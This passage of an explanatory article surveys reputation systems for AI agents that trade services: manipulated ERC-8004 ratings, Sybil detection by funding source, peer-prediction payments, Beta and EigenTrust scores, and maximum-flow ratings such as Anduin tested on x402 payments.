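Honest customers might not have bothered to attach a proof, so the researchers also checked whether each reviewer on Base had ever sent USDC, a digital dollar, in the form that x402 payments use. Only 6.2% had, and they wrote 5.1% of the ratings. The test counted a payment to anyone, even if it didn't go to the rated agent, but it would miss a customer who used a free service, paid by another method or rated from a separate account. It therefore shows that x402 payments did not back most of these ratings, but not that the raters had never used the agents.

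Even a genuine proof of payment may not show whom the customer paid. On Base, 669 ratings carried an x402 payment reference, and 668 of those payments went to the Agent Commerce Protocol's shared escrow account. The blockchain did not reliably link these payments to the rated agents.

In the earlier draft of ERC-8004, an agent that accepted a task would sign a permission for the customer to rate it. This would have blocked the competitor's 12 false ratings. As the draft acknowledged, a principal could still have authorised its own accounts. An agent could also have refused permission to a customer who looked likely to complain. The deployed contract bars only the agent's registered owner and operators from rating it, and an owner can get round this by opening another account.

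The researchers want every rating to refer to a verifiable payment or task, or at least the contract to count ratings with and without such a reference separately. The second option seems better for a new registry because it keeps ratings from people who used a free service while letting a buyer's software ignore those ratings.

### What a false rating costs and earns

The median agent needed one extra rating to reach 90, so the median cost of the manipulation was the fee for one rating, between $0.0027 and $0.055. To estimate what was at stake, the researchers added up the x402 payments they could trace to each agent on Base. Among agents with at least one such payment, the median had received $0.70, about 259 times the fee for a rating on Base. The mean was $16.74.

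Past income is only a rough measure of what a cheat can gain, because an agent that has received $0.70 has not made $0.70 in profit, and a better score earns nothing if no buyer looks at it. The study did not establish whether manipulated scores caused any losses. Still, manipulating a score costs so little that a small amount of extra business would cover it. If Cedar made $29 by sending filler to one customer, it could pay for more than 10,000 ratings on Base.

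The researchers suggest requiring a deposit that raters lose after a successful dispute, or weighting each rating by how much the rater has paid. Both would also make it more expensive for honest customers to leave a rating.

### Reviewers with a common source of money

The study flagged Sybils by tracing who funded their accounts. A new account needs a little of the blockchain's own currency to pay fees, and another account has to send it. The researchers recorded which account first funded each reviewer, followed these transfers back, and grouped reviewers whose funding led to the same source, including sources shared across chains. They left out funding that came from blockchain programs because these often serve unrelated users.

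Accounts with the same funder do not always have the same owner. For example, a currency exchange that pays out withdrawals from one account would be the first funder of many unrelated customers' accounts. The flagged percentages are therefore estimates of coordination, not counts of proven fraud.

Some groups of reviewers almost certainly coordinated their ratings. On Ethereum, nine reviewers with the same funder wrote 90 ratings of three agents, and 89% of the ratings were 100. On BSC, a group of 20 reviewers wrote 21,863 ratings of 312 agents, and almost three-quarters of the ratings were 70. On Base, one operator funded 80 accounts through a program. Each account gave ten agents a score of 100, and 79 of the 80 never made another transaction.

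Removing the flagged ratings left most of the affected agents with no score. For those with at least one other rating, the researchers compared scores before and after the removal. The flagged ratings had raised the median score by 11 points on Ethereum, but lowered it by 9.1 on BSC and 0.2 on Base. So the flagged reviewers were not all praising their own agents. Some may have been services that score agents automatically from several accounts. This is less serious than fraud, but the ratings still aren't customers' opinions.

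### Counts since May

The registries have grown quickly, but a small number of addresses still write a large share of the ratings. TrustAgent's *Most ERC-8004 reputation is manufactured* (2026) counted 374,082 ratings on Base on July 28, about three times the number in May. Three-quarters of them were about a single agent, and all of those came from 62 addresses, which had each written more than 4,500. By the start of December, Aspern had read 911,582 ratings, 34% of them written by ten addresses. Of the 236,802 agents with any rating, 92% had exactly one rater. Both companies sell checks on agents, so they gain if the problem looks serious, though TrustAgent has published its script and raw output.

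TrustAgent also sampled 150 rated agents and flagged only 8.8% of their ratings, against the study's 92.6% for Base. It attributes the gap to weighting, because its sample represents the typical agent, whereas a few huge operations dominate any count of ratings. Weighting can explain only part of the gap, since the study also counted by agent and found flagged ratings on 96.2% of rated agents. Most of the difference probably comes from the tests used to flag reviewers, or from ratings added since May. The two sources also disagree on how many agents have ratings. TrustAgent found 27,615 on Base in July, fewer than the study's 28,592 in May, although nobody can delete a rating from the registry. Every count shows the concentration, but the share of false ratings is much less certain.

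### Why honest customers stay silent

Besides removing false ratings, a reputation system has to collect honest ones. *Does ERC-8004 Form an Agent-to-Agent Trust Network?* (OB-David, 2026) found that about 95% of some 34,000 agents on Ethereum had no customer ratings by June 9, and that registered agents rarely rated one another. Many of these agents were placeholders that nobody could have hired, but customers of working agents also have little reason to leave ratings.

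The importer already has its translation by the time it can rate Alder. Judging the work properly might mean paying someone who reads Korean, and the benefit would go to later buyers. Miller, Resnick and Zeckhauser (2004), in *Eliciting Informative Feedback*, call the resulting shortage of feedback underprovision. They add that raters may hold back a bad rating out of kindness or fear of retaliation. People give more feedback than the theory predicts. In a large eBay sample from 1999, users left it on more than half of the transactions. An agent will leave such feedback only if its principal has set it up to do so.

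*Social Norms of Cooperation with Costly Reputation Building*, by Santos, Pacheco and Santos, models what happens when agents lose some of their own payoff by reporting. In a population of 50 agents, a donor can give up 1 unit of payoff to give a recipient 5. The recipient can then give up less than 1 unit to report what the donor did, and a social norm turns the report into a good or bad reputation. Agents tend to copy strategies that earn more, so if reporting brings no reward, staying silent spreads. Reputations then stop reflecting behaviour, and donors stop helping.

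Cooperation survived when donors could predict which recipients would report, because donors helped those recipients and refused the others. It also required one of two norms, stern judging or simple standing. Under stern judging, a donor earns a good reputation by helping recipients with good reputations and refusing those with bad ones. Simple standing is more lenient, because a donor earns a good reputation by helping anyone or by refusing a recipient with a bad reputation. Under two other well-known norms, cooperation stayed below 20%. Stern judging sustained some cooperation even when reporting cost 20% as much as helping and donors misjudged a recipient's intentions 10% of the time.

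Santos and colleagues recommend making reports easy to file and showing how often each member files them. Alder has a reason to be careful if it can see that the importer rates every job. But a dishonest seller could use the same display to find buyers it can cheat without consequences, and a new buyer has no rating history to show. The model also assumes that every report is true, so it does not address how to keep customers honest.

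### Paying for honest ratings

The operator could pay customers for ratings, but a flat fee rewards a careless rating as much as a careful one. Moderators at Slashdot, a technology news site, earned points for rating comments, and the staff noticed that some ratings came in faster than anyone could have read the comments.

A system that pays customers when their reports match can lead them to lie. Suppose half of all translation sellers are good and half are poor. Customers are satisfied with 85% of a good seller's jobs and 45% of a poor seller's, or 65% overall. If the importer receives a bad translation, the probability that the seller is good falls to 0.5 × 0.15 / 0.35 = 0.214, and the probability that another customer will be satisfied is 0.214 × 0.85 + 0.786 × 0.45 = 0.54. Another customer will still probably report "good", so an importer paid for matching reports would report "good"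 too.

Peer prediction, a method Miller and colleagues published in 2005, removes this temptation without anyone having to know whether the translation was good. The operator uses the importer's rating to forecast what another customer will report, then pays the importer according to how much probability the forecast gave to that customer's actual rating. The forecast chance that the other customer will report "good" is 71% if the importer reports "good" and 54% if it reports "bad".

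The operator could pay 13 + 10 ln p cents, where p is the probability the forecast gave to the other customer's actual rating and ln is the natural logarithm. Adding 13 keeps every payment above zero.

| Importer's report | Payment if the other customer reports "good" | Payment if the other customer reports "bad" |
|---|---|---|
| "Good" | 9.6 cents | 0.6 cents |
| "Bad" | 6.8 cents | 5.2 cents |

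After a bad translation, an honest report earns the importer an average of 0.54 × 6.8 + 0.46 × 5.2 = 6.1 cents. A false "good" earns 0.54 × 9.6 + 0.46 × 0.6 = 5.5 cents, because it makes the forecast too optimistic and the importer earns only 0.6 cents if the other customer is unhappy too. After a good translation, honesty earns about 7 cents and a false "bad" a little over 6. Honest reporting is therefore a Nash equilibrium, in which nobody gains by being the only one to change strategy.

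The importer also has to look at the translation before it can report honestly. Miller and colleagues show that an operator can compensate for that effort by multiplying all the payments. In this example, an importer that reports "good" without looking earns about 6.4 cents on average, and one that looks and reports honestly earns about 6.7, a gain of roughly a quarter of a cent. If checking the translation costs $2, the operator would have to multiply the payments by more than 800 to make it worthwhile. The best and worst payments for rating a $40 job would then differ by over $70.

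The forecasts also depend on a seller's quality staying stable, and Miller and colleagues warn that sellers can vary it on purpose. Because the method rewards customers for reporting what they saw, it cannot correct a mistake that they all make, such as praising a fluent but wrong translation. Buying agents that run on the same few language models could easily share such mistakes.

### Collusion

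If all the customers agree to report "good" every time, each earns a guaranteed 9.6 cents, compared with an average of 6.7 cents for honest reporting, and nobody has to look at the work. This is an equilibrium too, since a lone customer who reported "bad" would get only 6.8 cents.

Miller and colleagues suggest choosing the other customer at random after all the ratings are in, and having an outside expert examine suspicious patterns. The operator can also make customers fund one another's payments, so that they cannot all profit from colluding. Later work changed the payment rules. In *Truthful Reputation Mechanisms for Online Systems* (2007), Jurca designed payments to resist several kinds of coalition. *Putting Peer Prediction Under the Micro(economic)scope and Making Truth-telling Focal* (2016) showed how to make honest reporting pay more on average than any other equilibrium. But *Equilibrium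 Selection in Information Elicitation without Verification via Information Monotonicity* (2016) noted that such methods were seldom used in practice, and that people in laboratory experiments did not always tell the truth under them.

Raising the payment for honesty works on customers who care about the payment, but a seller that rates itself cares more about the jobs a high score will bring. If Beech's principal owns all twelve of its customers, whichever one the operator picks for comparison will also report "good". Under the payments above, the operator would pay the principal 12 × 9.6 cents, or about $1.15, for reviewing its own agent. Peer prediction can improve ratings from independent customers, but the operator first has to find out which customers are independent.

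## Turning the record into a score

Suppose for now that all ratings are honest and come from independent customers. The importer's agent still has to compare records of very different lengths. Besides the three sellers it already knows, it now considers Elm, which has 9 good ratings and no bad ones, and Fir, which has 90 good and 10 bad.

eBay's totals and OnSale's averages both handle such records badly. Miller, in *How Not To Sort By Average Rating*, points out that an average puts an item with 2 positive ratings above one with 100 positive and 1 negative, while a total puts an item with 55% positive ratings above one with 60% if it has ten times as many ratings.

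### The Beta score

Jøsang and Ismail (2002), in *The Beta Reputation System*, treat each agent as having an unknown success rate that its past jobs help to estimate. Before any job, every rate from 0 to 1 is equally likely, an assumption called a uniform prior. After g good and b bad outcomes, the likely rates follow a Beta distribution, a curve that narrows as evidence accumulates. Its mean is

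(g + 1) / (g + b + 2).

In effect, every agent starts with one imaginary good job and one imaginary bad one. Elm scores 10/11 = 0.91 and Fir scores 91/102 = 0.89.

The counts need not be whole numbers. A half-satisfactory job can add 0.5 to each count, and a valuable contract can add more than a cheap one. Beech's twelve jobs would then add little if they were all cheap ones, such as menus.

The mean leaves out how uncertain the estimate is. A cautious buyer can instead rank sellers by the lower 5% bound, the rate that a seller's true success rate exceeds with 95% probability. When every rating is good, the bound is 0.05^(1/(g + 1)). For mixed records, a spreadsheet can compute it as the 5th percentile of a Beta distribution with parameters g + 1 and b + 1. Elm's bound is 0.74 and Fir's is 0.84, so Fir now ranks first.

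Either order can be the right one. If the uniform prior is right, the mean is the probability that the next job will go well, so a buyer with one contract to place should prefer Elm. The lower bound makes sense when the buyer doubts the prior or the ratings, for example because nine ratings are easier to forge than a hundred. It also suits a buyer who will send one seller many jobs and would suffer repeatedly from a bad choice.

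### What an agent with no record gets

Every rule has to give Cedar some score, and designers have chosen very different ones.

*When AI Agents Compete for Jobs* (Chiu, Zhang and van der Schaar, 2025) simulated a job market for language-model agents and started newcomers at the community's average score. Without forgetting, an agent's score is (g + Wa) / (g + b + W), where a is the community average and W is the number of imaginary jobs that average counts as. When a = 0.5 and W = 2, the formula is the same as the Beta mean.

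Cairn, a live service where agents rate tools, data sources and one another, pulls scores based on little evidence towards 0.5. *Reputation as Community Memory for the Agentic Web* (Chard, Ellerm and colleagues, 2026) gives the score as c × mean + (1 − c) × 0.5, where c = n / (n + 3) is the confidence and n is the amount of evidence. An unrated agent gets a score of 0.5 with zero confidence, so that buyers can tell it from an average agent. But Cairn does not recommend agents with a confidence below 0.3.

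Miller recommends the Wilson lower bound, an older formula that serves a similar purpose to the Beta bound. *Deterministic Conflict Resolution for Shared Memory in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (Jlassi, Hasan and Chehab, 2026) uses the Wilson bound for high-stakes decisions about which agent's claims to keep in a shared memory.

| Rule | Cedar (no ratings) | Elm (9 good, 0 bad) | Beech (12 good, 0 bad) | Fir (90 good, 10 bad) | Alder (190 good, 10 bad) |
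|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good minus bad | 0 | 9 | 12 | 80 | 180 |
| Share of good ratings | None | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.90 | 0.95 |
| Beta mean, uniform prior | 0.50 | 0.91 | 0.93 | 0.89 | 0.95 |
| Beta mean, market average of 0.90 as prior (W = 2) | 0.90 | 0.98 | 0.99 | 0.90 | 0.95 |
| Cairn's score, all ratings fresh | 0.50 | 0.81 | 0.84 | 0.88 | 0.94 |
| Lower 5% bound of the Beta distribution | 0.05 | 0.74 | 0.79 | 0.84 | 0.92 |
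| Wilson lower bound (95% interval) | None | 0.70 | 0.76 | 0.83 | 0.91 |

Cedar's score ranges from 0.05 to 0.90 across the rows, although what is known about Cedar is the same in every row. A buyer that ranks agents by the lower bound penalises Cedar solely because there is no evidence about it, even though nothing suggests fraud.

The choice of rule also sets how long the penalty lasts. Suppose buyers hire sellers that score below 0.90 only at a discount. If Cedar does perfect work, it needs 8 jobs to reach 0.90 by the Beta mean and 28 by the lower bound. If it must charge $10 less than Alder for each of those jobs, its dues are $80 under the Beta mean and $280 under the lower bound.

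The generous rules also give some agents a reason to return under a new name. If newcomers start at 0.90, any agent that scores less than 0.90 gains by doing so. If they start at 0.50, only agents with more bad ratings than good ones gain. Under the lower bound, even an agent with one good rating and five bad ones scores 0.053, slightly more than a newcomer, so it has no reason to start again.

### Forgetting old evidence

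Alder's 200 ratings may describe a model that its principal has since replaced. Jøsang and Ismail therefore multiply the old totals by a forgetting factor λ, between 0 and 1, each time a new outcome arrives:

g ← λg + 1 after a good job, and g ← λg after a bad one,

with b treated the same way in reverse. When λ = 1, nothing fades, and when λ = 0, only the latest job counts.

In one of their examples, an agent does 25 good jobs and then 25 bad ones. If old jobs keep their full weight, the agent's Beta mean falls to 0.50 only after the last bad job. With a forgetting factor of λ = 0.9, it drops below 0.50 after the seventh.

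The forgetting that gives this speed also caps every score. At λ = 0.9, even an endless run of perfect jobs counts as only ten jobs' worth of evidence, so the Beta mean can never exceed 11/12 ≈ 0.92 and the lower 5% bound can never exceed 0.76. Forgetting therefore narrows the gap between newcomers and established agents by taking away credit that the established agents have earned.

Discounting older jobs also reduces the weight of past fraud. At λ = 0.9, a fraud has only a tenth of its original weight after 22 more jobs. If the operator ignores the value of jobs, a cheat can reduce the weight of a fraud on a $40 contract this much by doing 22 one-cent jobs.

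Cairn avoids this by making evidence fade with time instead of with each job. Its half-life is three days, which suits online tools that can break overnight but penalises agents that get little work. By its formula, an agent that does one flawless job a week never gets above a confidence of 0.29, so on the default settings Cairn never recommends it. Even with 200 fresh ratings, Alder would drop out of the recommendations after about 22 days without a new one. A fraudster with ten fresh bad ratings can wait a month and, without changing its name, see its score recover from 0.18 to almost exactly 0.50, the score a newcomer gets.

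Jlassi and colleagues use a longer half-life of 30 days, but their scores also drift towards 0.5. After 90 idle days, an agent at 0.95 falls to 0.56 and one at 0.10 rises to 0.45. *Deliberative Curation* (2026), a protocol for knowledge bases that AI agents maintain, instead shrinks both Beta parameters in the same proportion, which increases the uncertainty without changing the mean. A cheat therefore can't improve its average by staying idle. Alder also keeps its good average while idle, but a buyer that ranks by the lower bound will trust it less as time passes.

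A reputation system is used to forecast an agent's performance and to deter cheating, and no single half-life suits both purposes. An agent's skill can change with the next model update, so a forecast should rely on recent jobs. A principal's willingness to cheat probably changes more slowly, and a punishment that expires in a few days deters little. An operator can keep a performance record that fades quickly and a separate record of proven misconduct that fades slowly.

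### Weighing the raters with EigenTrust

The formulas so far count every customer equally. Jøsang and Ismail also give a formula that discounts a rating according to the rater's own reputation. A good rating from an agent with three good ratings counts as half a rating, and one from an agent with no record counts for nothing. New agents, which already lack customers, therefore also lack influence as raters.

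This is circular, because the raters' own reputations depend on other raters. *The EigenTrust Algorithm for Reputation Management in P2P Networks* (Kamvar, Schlosser and Garcia-Molina, 2003) solved this problem for file-sharing networks, whose members (peers) download files from one another. The same method works for agents that hire one another.

Each agent i first counts its satisfactory and unsatisfactory dealings with each other agent j. The difference is s_ij, and any negative difference becomes zero. Agent i then divides these numbers by their sum:

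c_ij = max(s_ij, 0) / Σ_j max(s_ij, 0).

These normalised values add up to 1, so an agent cannot gain influence by handing out huge ratings. The system then repeatedly updates every agent's global trust t:

new t_j = (1 − a)(c_1j t_1 + c_2j t_2 + … + c_nj t_n) + a p_j.

The bracket adds up the other agents' ratings of j, each weighted by the trust score of the agent that gave it. The last term gives a fixed share of the total trust, a, to a few pre-trusted agents, such as those of the network's founders. If there is only one such agent, its p is 1 and every other agent's p is 0.

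In an example with three agents, P, Q and R, P is pre-trusted and a = 0.2. P gives three-quarters of its trust to Q and one-quarter to R. Q divides its trust equally between P and R, and R gives all of its trust to P. If P starts with all the trust, the shares change as follows.

| Round | P | Q | R |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1.00 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.20 | 0.60 | 0.20 |
| 2 | 0.60 | 0.12 | 0.28 |
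| 3 | 0.47 | 0.36 | 0.17 |
| Final | 0.49 | 0.29 | 0.22 |

In the first round, for example, Q receives 0.8 × 0.75 × 1.00 = 0.60. The final shares satisfy all the equations at once, so further rounds don't change them. They measure only relative standing, so Q's 0.29 does not mean that 29% of its jobs go well.

The pre-trusted agent matters most when others collude. Suppose one cheat controls Q and R, which praise only each other, and P has never had a good job from either. If all three start with equal shares and none is pre-trusted, Q and R keep at least two-thirds of all trust by passing it back and forth. If P is pre-trusted, their combined share shrinks by a fifth each round, towards zero.

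However, the protection is fragile in such a small network. If Q does one good job for P, and P has no other satisfactory supplier, all of P's trust goes to Q. The final shares are then 0.20 for P, 0.44 for Q and 0.36 for R, so the cheat holds 80% of the trust through Q and R. P's approval helps a cheat less when P has many good suppliers, which is a reason to pre-trust agents that trade widely.

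EigenTrust gives newcomers the same trust score as known cheats, zero, because its formula treats no experience and bad experience alike. Kamvar and colleagues intended this, so that a cheat would gain nothing by changing its name. But if everyone chose the most trusted peer, newcomers would never be chosen. In a simulation of 20 honest peers, this rule sent more and more downloads to a single peer, which was different in each run, so that peer's success was largely luck. Kamvar and colleagues instead made the chance of choosing a peer proportional to its trust, and reserved a 10% chance of choosing a peer with zero trust.

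Chard and colleagues found another reason to keep trying agents with low scores. They simulated agents that always gave wrong answers and measured detection by F1, which is 1 when the system flags all of these agents and no others. F1 was 0.94 when agents chose partners in proportion to their scores. It fell to 0.07 when they used only partners above a minimum score and confidence, because they avoided the suspected agents and so didn't collect the evidence needed to identify them.

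Later designs combine the two approaches. *Deliberative Curation* feeds Beta scores into EigenTrust, and *Internet 3.0* (2025) proposes a ranking of agents that adds time decay and can produce a separate rank for each type of task.

### One number for different kinds of work

Skill in one task often does not carry over to another. *Towards Outcome-Oriented, Task-Agnostic Evaluation of AI Agents* (2025) compared agent designs across five fields. The designs included ReAct, which alternates reasoning with actions, and chain-of-thought, which reasons step by step. Chain-of-thought completed 82% of legal tasks against ReAct's 73%, but 70% of finance tasks against ReAct's 77%. Chain-of-thought's average over the five fields was about two points higher, so a buyer who relied on the average would choose the weaker agent for finance work.

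Online marketplaces for human workers have the same weakness. *Dynamic, Multidimensional, and Skillset-Specific Reputation Systems for Online Work* (Kokkodis, 2021) criticises them for pooling ratings across skills and assuming that a worker's quality never changes.

*AgentReputation* (Chishti, Oyinloye and Li, May 2026) proposes a framework that keeps a record for each type of work and also records how carefully each job was checked. A verification regime specifies what a check covers, which method it uses and what counts as success. Each checked job produces an entry with the agent, the task, the regime, the outcome, the strength of the check, the time and any later dispute or penalty. Checks are ranked by strength, with scanning code without running it below running automated tests, and both below an expert's attempt to break the code.

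The entries go onto reputation cards, one for each type of work. A policy engine, software that applies the operator's rules, uses the relevant card to decide which agent gets a job, what data it may see, how large a deposit it must pay and how closely to check the result.

Chishti and colleagues illustrate this with a security audit of a financial program that handles $10 million. One candidate has completed 500 debugging tasks with a 92% success rate in automated tests, and ten security tasks that only automated scanners checked. The other has completed 50 debugging tasks at 88%, and 30 security audits at 85% under expert review. A single score would probably favour the first candidate. The policy engine ignores the debugging cards and ranks the second higher, and it either rejects the first or requires a larger deposit from it. For expert-reviewed security work, the lower 5% bound is roughly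 0.7 for the second candidate and 0.05 for the first, which is treated as a newcomer because none of its 510 jobs was of that kind.

AgentReputation is a conceptual framework, and Chishti and colleagues report no experiment or deployment. They also leave open how to measure the strength of a check, which is a serious gap because a card has to combine checks of different strengths. A ranking can place an expert review above an automated test, but it can't determine whether the review should count as much as three tests or three hundred.

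Separate records also repeat the cold start problem for each type of work. If Alder's 200 jobs covered 20 types of work equally, it would have ten ratings for each, and even ten perfect ratings give a lower bound of only 0.76. Jlassi and colleagues accept this drawback and start an agent with a good coding record at 0.5 in medicine, so that its reputation in coding cannot override a medical specialist. A less drastic option is to let the record in related work set the prior. Alder's record in contracts could give it a higher starting score in patents, and its first few patent jobs would outweigh that prior.

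Narrow records can still help newcomers as a group by giving them more places to start. In the market that Chiu and colleagues simulated, agents could do several jobs at once, so those with the best reputations took much of the work. The Gini coefficient is 0 when all agents share equally and close to 1 when one takes everything. With 100 agents acting at random, it was 0.70 when there was one type of job and 0.24 when there were 64 types, with a separate reputation for each.

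### When everyone's rating rises

A score also loses meaning if raters become more generous. Filippas, Horton and Golden (2020), in *Reputation Inflation*, studied a large online labour market where the share of jobs with a perfect five-star rating grew from 33% to 85% in six years. The average rating rose from 3.74 stars at the start of 2007 to 4.85 in May 2016.

Some of the work may have improved. To separate improvement from inflation, the researchers trained a model on early reviews to predict the stars from the text, then applied it to later reviews. The predicted ratings rose much less than the actual ones, which suggests lower standards caused more than half of the increase. Employers who called a worker's output "terrible" gave 1.4 stars on average in 2008 and 2.4 in 2015.

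Employers were more candid in private. Of those who told the platform confidentially that they would definitely not hire a worker again, 28.4% gave that worker four or more stars in public. After ten months, the platform began to publish the private ratings as averages over several employers, so workers generally could not tell who had given which rating. The private ratings started to rise at once. Fear of retaliation cannot easily explain this, so the likely reason is that employers did not want to harm the workers' prospects. This makes inflation self-reinforcing, because as bad ratings become rarer, each one does more damage and employers become less willing to give one.

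Compassion for workers may not be the whole explanation, because wine ratings have risen too. *Expertise, accuracy, and reputation inflation in the wine market* (Janssen and Ribar, 2025) found that average ratings on the wine site Vivino rose from 3.67 to 3.86 between 2014 and 2020, while the ratings predicted from the review texts stayed flat. Experts raised their ratings by 0.20 points and other users by 0.15, although the researchers had expected experts to resist the trend.

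Rating inflation makes good and poor sellers harder to tell apart. Suppose a good translator satisfies 95% of its customers and a poor one 70%, and half of the dissatisfied customers report "good" anyway. Their shares of "good" ratings become 97.5% and 85%. The gap halves, so a buyer needs more than twice as many ratings to distinguish the two with the same confidence.

A rising average score also increases the newcomer's penalty if the starting score stays fixed. On a scale from 0 to 1, the labour market's average rose from 0.69 in 2007 to 0.96 in 2016. The gap between that average and a newcomer's neutral starting score of 0.5 would have grown from 0.19 to 0.46, without any change in the rule or in the quality of newcomers.

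Agents that rate other agents may not share people's reluctance to cause harm. Chard and colleagues had a language model apply written criteria to three comments from each of 5,000 agents on Moltbook. Its ratings barely correlated with the agents' karma, the site's measure of popularity (r = 0.02). A second model rated some of the same comments and largely agreed with the first (r = 0.85). But models differ in severity. In *Agents-as-Peers* (2026), 12 agents rated one another's answers, and those with lower scores tended to rate more generously. If cheap, lenient models began writing more of a market's ratings, the average rating would rise even if no seller had improved.

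An operator can correct for differences in rating strictness by comparing each rating with the same rater's other ratings, or with the usual rating for that type of seller that month. Discarding old ratings also helps, because those from stricter periods would otherwise put long-standing agents at a disadvantage.

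## Keeping fake identities from manufacturing a reputation

Averages and Beta scores are reliable only if the ratings come from independent customers, and Beech's twelve customers may all be accounts owned by its principal. Verifying who owns each account would expose this, but an open market has nobody to do it. The other option is a formula that gives fake accounts little influence, however many there are.

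Payments are a promising basis for such a formula because paying a stranger costs the full price, whereas paying oneself costs only the transaction fee. Ramji and colleagues base their Anduin ratings on this difference and put the average fee for an x402 payment at $0.017.

### Three counts that fake accounts defeat

The simplest rule counts a seller's customers. If Beech's principal opens 200 accounts and each buys one job from Beech, the principal gets the money back and pays 200 × $0.017 = $3.40 in fees.

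A stricter rule counts only customers who have also bought from sellers the importer already uses. This is collaborative filtering, the method behind "customers also bought" suggestions in online shops. Suppose the importer has paid Alder, which also sells dictionary lookups for a cent each. Ten fake accounts can each buy a lookup from Alder and then a job from Beech. The lookups cost ten cents and the fees on the twenty purchases come to 34 cents, so Beech gains ten customers who count under this rule for 44 cents.

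If the operator instead added up how much these shared customers have spent with Beech, the measure would be even easier to defeat. One fake account could buy a lookup from Alder and then pay Beech $10,000. Because the $10,000 never leaves the principal's control, the attack costs two fees and a cent.

### Why it matters who is asking

Alice Cheng and Eric Friedman proved in 2005 that no symmetric reputation formula can stop an agent from using fake accounts to overtake others, unless the formula is useless, such as one that gives everybody the same score. A formula is symmetric if its scores depend only on the pattern of ratings or payments, so that swapping two agents' names would swap their scores.

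To see why, suppose Cedar's principal registers a twin for every agent in the market and has the twins repeat every rating. If a real customer praised Alder, that customer's twin praises Alder's twin. The two halves of the market now look identical, so a symmetric formula must give Alder and its twin the same score. Cedar's principal therefore owns an agent with Alder's reputation. An attacker rarely has to copy the whole market. In the university lecture *Incentives in online systems II*, Loiseau (2016) gives a stronger version of the theorem in which a single extra account is enough.

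The trick fails if the importer measures trust from its own position. The importer has paid Alder, but it has never paid Alder's twin or anyone else in the copied half, and payments among the fake accounts don't change that.

A reputation formula must start from a trusted position, but some formulas that do are still easy to manipulate. EigenTrust, for example, gives a fixed share of trust to pre-trusted agents. Suppose P is the only pre-trusted agent and its share is 0.2. P divides its trust equally between Q and R, and both return all of theirs to P. Q and R each end up with 0.22 of the total. Q then creates a fake agent, S, and the two pass all their trust to each other. Q's share rises to 0.33 and R's falls to 0.12, although neither has done any new work. *Achieving Sybil-Proofness in Distributed Work Systems* (Stannat, Ileri and colleagues, 2021) describes this attack on personalised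 PageRank, a close relative of EigenTrust.

Rating sellers by maximum flow makes it harder for fake identities to manufacture a reputation. Each payment is treated as a pipe whose capacity is the number of dollars paid, and a seller's rating is the most water that could flow through the pipes from the importer to the seller at one time. Payments that circulate between Q and S don't increase the flow from the importer to Q, so Q gains nothing from S.

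Loiseau's lecture calls maximum flow value-sybilproof, meaning that none of an attacker's accounts can score higher than the attacker would with one account. An attacker may still overtake a rival by lowering the rival's score. If some of the rival's trust flows through the attacker, the attacker can receive trust in one account and recommend the rival from another, so that this trust no longer reaches the rival. Stannat and colleagues count maximum flow as safe against overtaking too, but this example supports the lecture.

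Even when no fake account can outscore the attacker, a hundred of them can each score nearly as high. If other agents give each account some work, the attacker profits from all hundred. Nasrulin, Ishmaev and Pouwelse (2022), in *MeritRank*, therefore try to limit what an attacker gains from fake accounts instead of preventing them. They conjecture that no reputation system can be widely applicable, free of trusted parties and Sybil-resistant at once.

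### How Anduin rates a seller

Bazaar, a 2011 system for online markets by Post, Shah and Mislove, computed the maximum flow between buyer and seller over past successful transactions. It treated a proposed purchase as safe if that flow exceeded the price. An agent can use this test to decide whether to buy from Cedar, but it needs a ranking to choose among hundreds of sellers.

Anduin, a reputation system that Ramji and colleagues developed at the payments company Circle, builds a graph with buyers on one side and sellers on the other. It connects each buyer to the sellers it has recently paid. An agent that both buys and sells appears on both sides.

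The rating of a seller new to the importer comes from routes with three steps:

importer → a seller it has paid → another customer of that seller → the new seller.

If the importer has paid Alder, and a publisher has paid both Alder and Elm, a route runs from the importer through Alder and the publisher to Elm. Each step has a capacity equal to the dollars paid. Sellers that no such route reaches, such as Cedar, get no rating.

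Suppose the importer has paid Alder $4, the publisher has paid Alder and Elm $8 each, and a law firm has paid Alder and Elm $1 each. The paper uses these amounts to compare three ratings.

The first is the plain maximum flow, which gives Elm a rating of 4 because the importer's $4 is the narrowest point on the way to Elm. The law firm's business doesn't raise the rating, because the publisher's pipes can already carry the whole $4.

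The second rating, the sum, gives each shared customer its own copy of the importer's $4. A customer's contribution is

min(bridge, amount the customer paid the new seller),

where the bridge compares what the importer and the customer paid each known seller, takes the smaller amount and adds these up. The publisher contributes min(4, 8) = 4 and the law firm min(1, 1) = 1, so Elm's rating is 5.

The third, the amplified flow, also makes one copy of the $4 for each shared customer, but lets the customers pool the copies. The two copies total $8, and the publisher alone can carry all of it, so Elm's rating is 8. A customer who has spent heavily with both sellers can therefore add more to the rating.

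Suppose Cedar's principal wants to forge a rating. Every route to Cedar passes through an account that has paid both Cedar and one of the importer's known sellers. If no honest customer has paid Cedar, all these accounts belong to the principal. Whatever flows to Cedar must first pass through their payments to the known sellers, so if those payments total m dollars, the rating cannot exceed m under any of the three rules.

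The number of accounts doesn't affect this limit. Eighty fake customers who each pay Alder ten cents support a rating of at most 8, the same as two who pay $4 each. The principal can't raise the limit by increasing payments between the fake customers and Cedar, because the payments to Alder are the bottleneck.

| Rule | What happens to the importer's $4 | Elm's rating | What a cheat must pay Alder to match Elm |
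|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum flow | The two customers share it | 4 | $4 |
| Sum | Each customer has a copy | 5 | $5 |
| Amplified flow | The customers pool two copies | 8 | $8 |

In this example, an attacker must spend more to match Elm's rating under the variants because they give Elm more credit for its real customers. But unlike the variants, plain maximum flow caps every rating at the total the importer has paid its known sellers, no matter how much an attacker spends.

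### The test on x402 payments

Ramji and colleagues tested the ratings on their 66 million x402 payments. They computed ratings from the 90 days up to June 21, 2026, and checked which new seller each buyer paid first in the next 30 days. They included only sellers with at least two customers, which left 3,649.

Of 136,646 buyers in those 90 days, 3,656 bought anything in the next 30, and 813 of these tried a new seller that qualified. The results therefore describe only 0.6% of buyers. These 813 buyers had an average of about 381 candidate sellers, so a random first recommendation would be right about 0.3% of the time.

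The researchers measured the cost of an attack by adding a fake seller to the graph, allowing it any number of fake customers, and computing the minimum it would have to spend to reach a given place in the buyers' rankings.

| Rule | First recommendation correct | First place with all 813 buyers | Top 25 with all 813 buyers | First place with the largest buyer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Usage count | 3.7% | $217,539 | $310 | Not reported |
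| Spending by shared customers | 12.1% | $0.02 | $0.02 | Not reported |
| Number of shared customers (collaborative filtering) | 23.2% | $358 | $50 | $1.86 |
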